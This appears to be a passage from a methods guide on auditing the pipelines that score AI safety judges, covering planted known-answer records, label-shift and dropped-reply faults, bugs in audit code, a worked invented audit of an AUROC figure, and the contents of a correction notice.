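
Planted records test the parts of the program that a stand-in judge skips. The auditor writes perhaps twenty responses, half plainly harmful and half plainly harmless, and keeps their correct labels in the test code. Each response contains an invented word that occurs nowhere else. After a run with the real judge, the auditor searches for each word in the saved requests, the raw replies and the joined table. It should appear once in each, and in the table it should sit beside the correct label.

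The planted texts should include features that often cause trouble, such as an accented letter, a line break at the end, an opening shared with another record, or harmful content only at the end of a very long response. The auditor removes all the planted texts before computing the AUROC for the report.

The evaluation program in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) identified results by task name alone, so results from different models overwrote or merged with each other, and 290 units became 202 rows. A test with two planted responses that had the same task name but came from different models would have exposed the fault, because the program would have produced only one row.

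Planted records can also reveal a shift inside the label file. Suppose someone moves the gold column down one row in a spreadsheet but leaves the identifiers and text hashes where they are. The keys are still unique, every row has a match and all the hashes agree. The oracle reads the shifted labels, so its AUROC is still 1. With 300 harmful and 700 benign records in random order, about 42% of the labels are wrong.

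If planted records sit in adjacent rows and alternate between harmful and harmless, nearly all of them will now have the wrong label. This check works only if the team planted the records before the shift. An auditor who arrives later has to read a sample of joined rows instead.

A published result can also serve as a known answer. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) accepts the code that connects a benchmark to its audit only after that code exactly reproduces the official evaluation. A safety team can likewise check that its pipeline reproduces a public judge's published results from the saved scores. A match shows that the two programs give the same result, but both could contain the same mistake.

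The auditor can test the checks by deliberately breaking copies of the evaluation, for example by shifting the labels by one row in one copy, deleting 5% of the records in another, and reversing the labels from one source in a third. The auditor notes which check stops the program in each case. An unbroken copy must also pass, since a check that always raises an alarm is useless.

Someone other than the author of the checks should choose the faults. People tend to plant faults they have already thought of, which their checks will catch. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits systems that combine several language models, finalized its checker before a separate generator produced the test faults. The checker caught 1,852 of 1,856 faulty records and raised no false alarms on an equal number of clean ones. About a third of the faults would have changed the conclusion of a comparison.

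Chen's tests caught 54 of the 57 planted combinations that behaved differently from the correct scorer. The three misses were the same fault in three settings. The faulty scorer suppressed its own error message, so the check meant to catch it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. Chen wrote all the faults, so this result is weak evidence of how many unknown faults the tests would catch.

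### Faults in the audit code

An audit program can have the same kinds of fault as the evaluation it examines. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong gold answers in MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. They ran three models and flagged a question if every readable answer was the same option and that option was not the gold answer.

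An early version of the audit code filled gold answers into the models' answers. This made the models appear to agree with gold answers they had contradicted, so the audit flagged only 12 questions. Without the filling, it flagged 134. These are candidates for human review, not confirmed errors, but reviewers would not have seen 122 of them if the faulty code had been used.

A count of twelve would have been easy to believe, because it is 0.8% of a carefully filtered benchmark. A planted question would probably have exposed the fault. For example, if three stand-in models all answer B to the planted question and its gold answer is C, a working audit would have to flag it.

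Degtiarev and colleagues ran one test with known answers. HallusionBench has 951 yes/no questions, and its makers marked which ones depend on the image. The audit measures how much the image helped the models, and this measure separated the image-dependent questions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than chance. They concluded that their evidence doesn't support using the audit on yes/no questions.

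A check can pass because it hasn't tested anything. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a program that planted faults to test whether the completion checks for AI agents would wrongly accept them. Some of the checks crashed without giving a verdict. The program left those cases out of the total, so the rate of wrong acceptances looked perfect. The fix was to count a missing verdict as a failed test.

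Khaous and Wisniewski had a test suite that passed because it found no test files. They also describe a setting meant to control how the program averaged its data. Changing it had no effect, because the program read the value from a configuration file that nothing wrote to.

Their most damaging defects produced plausible numbers and internally consistent files, so checking only that the program ran would not catch them. In one language, averaging the two sides of a comparison differently made an effect look four times its true size. The effect was in the expected direction, and it was the motivating result of a draft for six weeks.

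Another defect was discovered because the same figure appeared as 0.3280 in one table and 0.3298 in another. The program had stored some numbers with too little precision, which changed the order of very small distances. Rounding both figures to 0.33 would have hidden the problem. A safety team can look for similar discrepancies by computing its AUROC twice, once with scikit-learn and once by counting pairs, and comparing all the digits.

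*Patching the Protocol* (2026) recommends spending the most review time on errors that produce no symptoms. This recommendation is based on very few cases, but it makes sense because people notice a crash even without a review.

Repairs can introduce new faults. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe seven faults in their own audit of safety benchmarks, one of which they created while fixing another. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, compared the probabilities of two answer words, but it used only the model's 50 most likely words, which usually included neither. When both were missing, it defaulted to the more common class, so rewording the questions appeared to have exactly zero effect. They found the fault by reading the raw probabilities.

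For every repair, Li and colleagues now require a test that fails on the old code and an inspection of the new output. For an AUROC pipeline, it is sensible to rerun all the known-answer tests after each repair, because the repair may introduce a fault unrelated to the one it fixed. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) recommends making programs fail loudly instead of recording a plausible wrong number. It also reports that a dry run without model calls caught some defects before they cost anything.

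### One audit, from start to finish

In this invented audit, a team tests a judge on 1,000 responses to different prompts. The gold labels mark 300 as harmful and 700 as benign, and the team reports an AUROC of 0.93. The oracle run gives 1 and the random runs average 0.50.

However, the joined table for the real judge has only 900 rows. The judge explains its reasoning before giving a score, and 100 of its replies reached the length limit before they got to the score, so the program dropped them. The oracle run didn't expose this problem because the oracle's replies are only a few characters long.

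Replies are missing for 60 harmful responses (20% of that class) and 40 benign ones (6%). The auditor can work out how much they could change the AUROC before running the judge again. The 240 × 660 = 158,400 scored pairs are about 75% of the 210,000 pairs in the full set, so the full-set AUROC could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95. Filling in the lowest possible score for every missing reply gives an AUROC of 0.753, and filling in the highest gives 0.896.

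The auditor then raises the length limit and runs the judge on the 100 missing responses. Including 50 responses that already had scores would show whether the new limit changes those scores. Chen similarly checked that the corrected scoring gave the same result for all 137 episodes that the fault couldn't have affected.

The 60 harmful responses outrank a benign one only 60% of the time, while the 40 benign responses behave like the other benign ones. The AUROC on the full set is therefore:

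(240 × 0.93 + 60 × 0.60) / 300 = 0.864

Next, three raters relabel all 1,000 responses without seeing the scores or the old labels. They find that 24 of the 300 responses labelled harmful are benign (*a* = 0.08), and 14 of the 700 labelled benign are harmful (*b* = 0.02). The inverse formula gives an estimate of the true AUROC:

(0.864 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.904

The two faults partly cancelled out, so fixing only one could have made the estimate worse. Dropping the unparsed replies raised the AUROC by 0.066, and the wrong labels lowered it by about 0.040, so the reported 0.93 was only about 0.026 too high. An auditor who restored the replies and then stopped looking would have reported 0.864, which is further from the fully corrected 0.904 than the original figure was. Correcting only the labels would have given about 0.978, if the error rates were the same in the 900 scored rows.

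The estimate of 0.904 assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the judge's scores. If the 38 mislabelled responses instead had scores typical of their old labels, correcting them would lower the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.834.

Since every record now has a new label, the auditor can recompute the AUROC directly, without the formula. The new labels make 290 responses harmful and 710 benign. Suppose the program prints 0.892, with a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 0.92. The auditor should report this figure, which is slightly below 0.904. The difference suggests that the judge made some of the same mistakes as the original labellers.

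### The correction notice

The team now has to tell people who have read or cited the old figure. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a record of each fault with eight fields:

- an identifier and the type of fault
- when and how someone found it
- which results it affected
- what readers would have seen in the published numbers
- whether it was in the original program or came from a repair
- the fix, and a test that fails on the old code
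- the change in each affected result
- whether any part of the fault remains

They consider a record impossible to audit if it omits either the symptom that readers would have seen or the size of the change.

Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, gives a good example from a test of a model that finds clauses in contracts. The original analysis found that the model recovered 77.68% of the reference passages. Correcting the matching rule raised this to 81.95%, and reselecting the thresholds under the corrected rule raised it to 82.18%. Reporting the steps separately shows that correcting the matching rule caused nearly all of the change. Tekin also lists the withdrawn conclusions and keeps the original files unchanged.

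The effect of each correction can depend on the order in which the corrections are applied. In the worked audit, the label correction comes after the missing replies are restored, and it would have a different effect on the 900 rows alone. Hegde measured each correction on the version of the program in use at the time, and warns that the resulting changes aren't comparable with each other or with the final result. Applying the corrections in a stated order to the same saved files avoids this problem.

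A notice for the worked audit could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old figure | AUROC 0.930, computed on 900 of 1,000 responses |
| Causes | The program dropped 100 replies that reached the length limit before giving a score (60 harmful, 40 benign); 38 gold labels were wrong |
| New figure | 0.892 on all 1,000 responses (95% interval 0.87 to 0.92); 0.864 with the replies restored and the old labels |
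| Conclusions withdrawn | That the judge exceeds the team's minimum of 0.90; that it ranks better than a rival judge with an AUROC of 0.91 |
| Test added | A planted response that produces a long reply; the program now stops unless it has 1,000 scores |
| Files released | Old and new scores, old and new labels, raters' votes, raw replies, the script for each step, and a hash of every file |

The rival's AUROC of 0.91 was computed with the old labels, so the corrected figures don't show that the rival is better. The team has to recompute the rival's AUROC on all 1,000 responses with the new labels before ranking the two.

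Readers should be able to recompute every figure in the notice from the released files. An early preprint of *Bounded Loops* reported 65 defects, a number that came from release notes and that nobody could reproduce from the code. The later version reports 47, which readers can count in the published tests.

The raw replies are worth keeping even if the scores seem sufficient. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* found a fault in its parser and corrected it by reprocessing the saved predictions. A team that had kept only the scores would have to call the judge again, and its provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. If the responses contain dangerous instructions, the team can publish the identifiers, scores, labels and hashes, and give the texts only to reviewers who need them.
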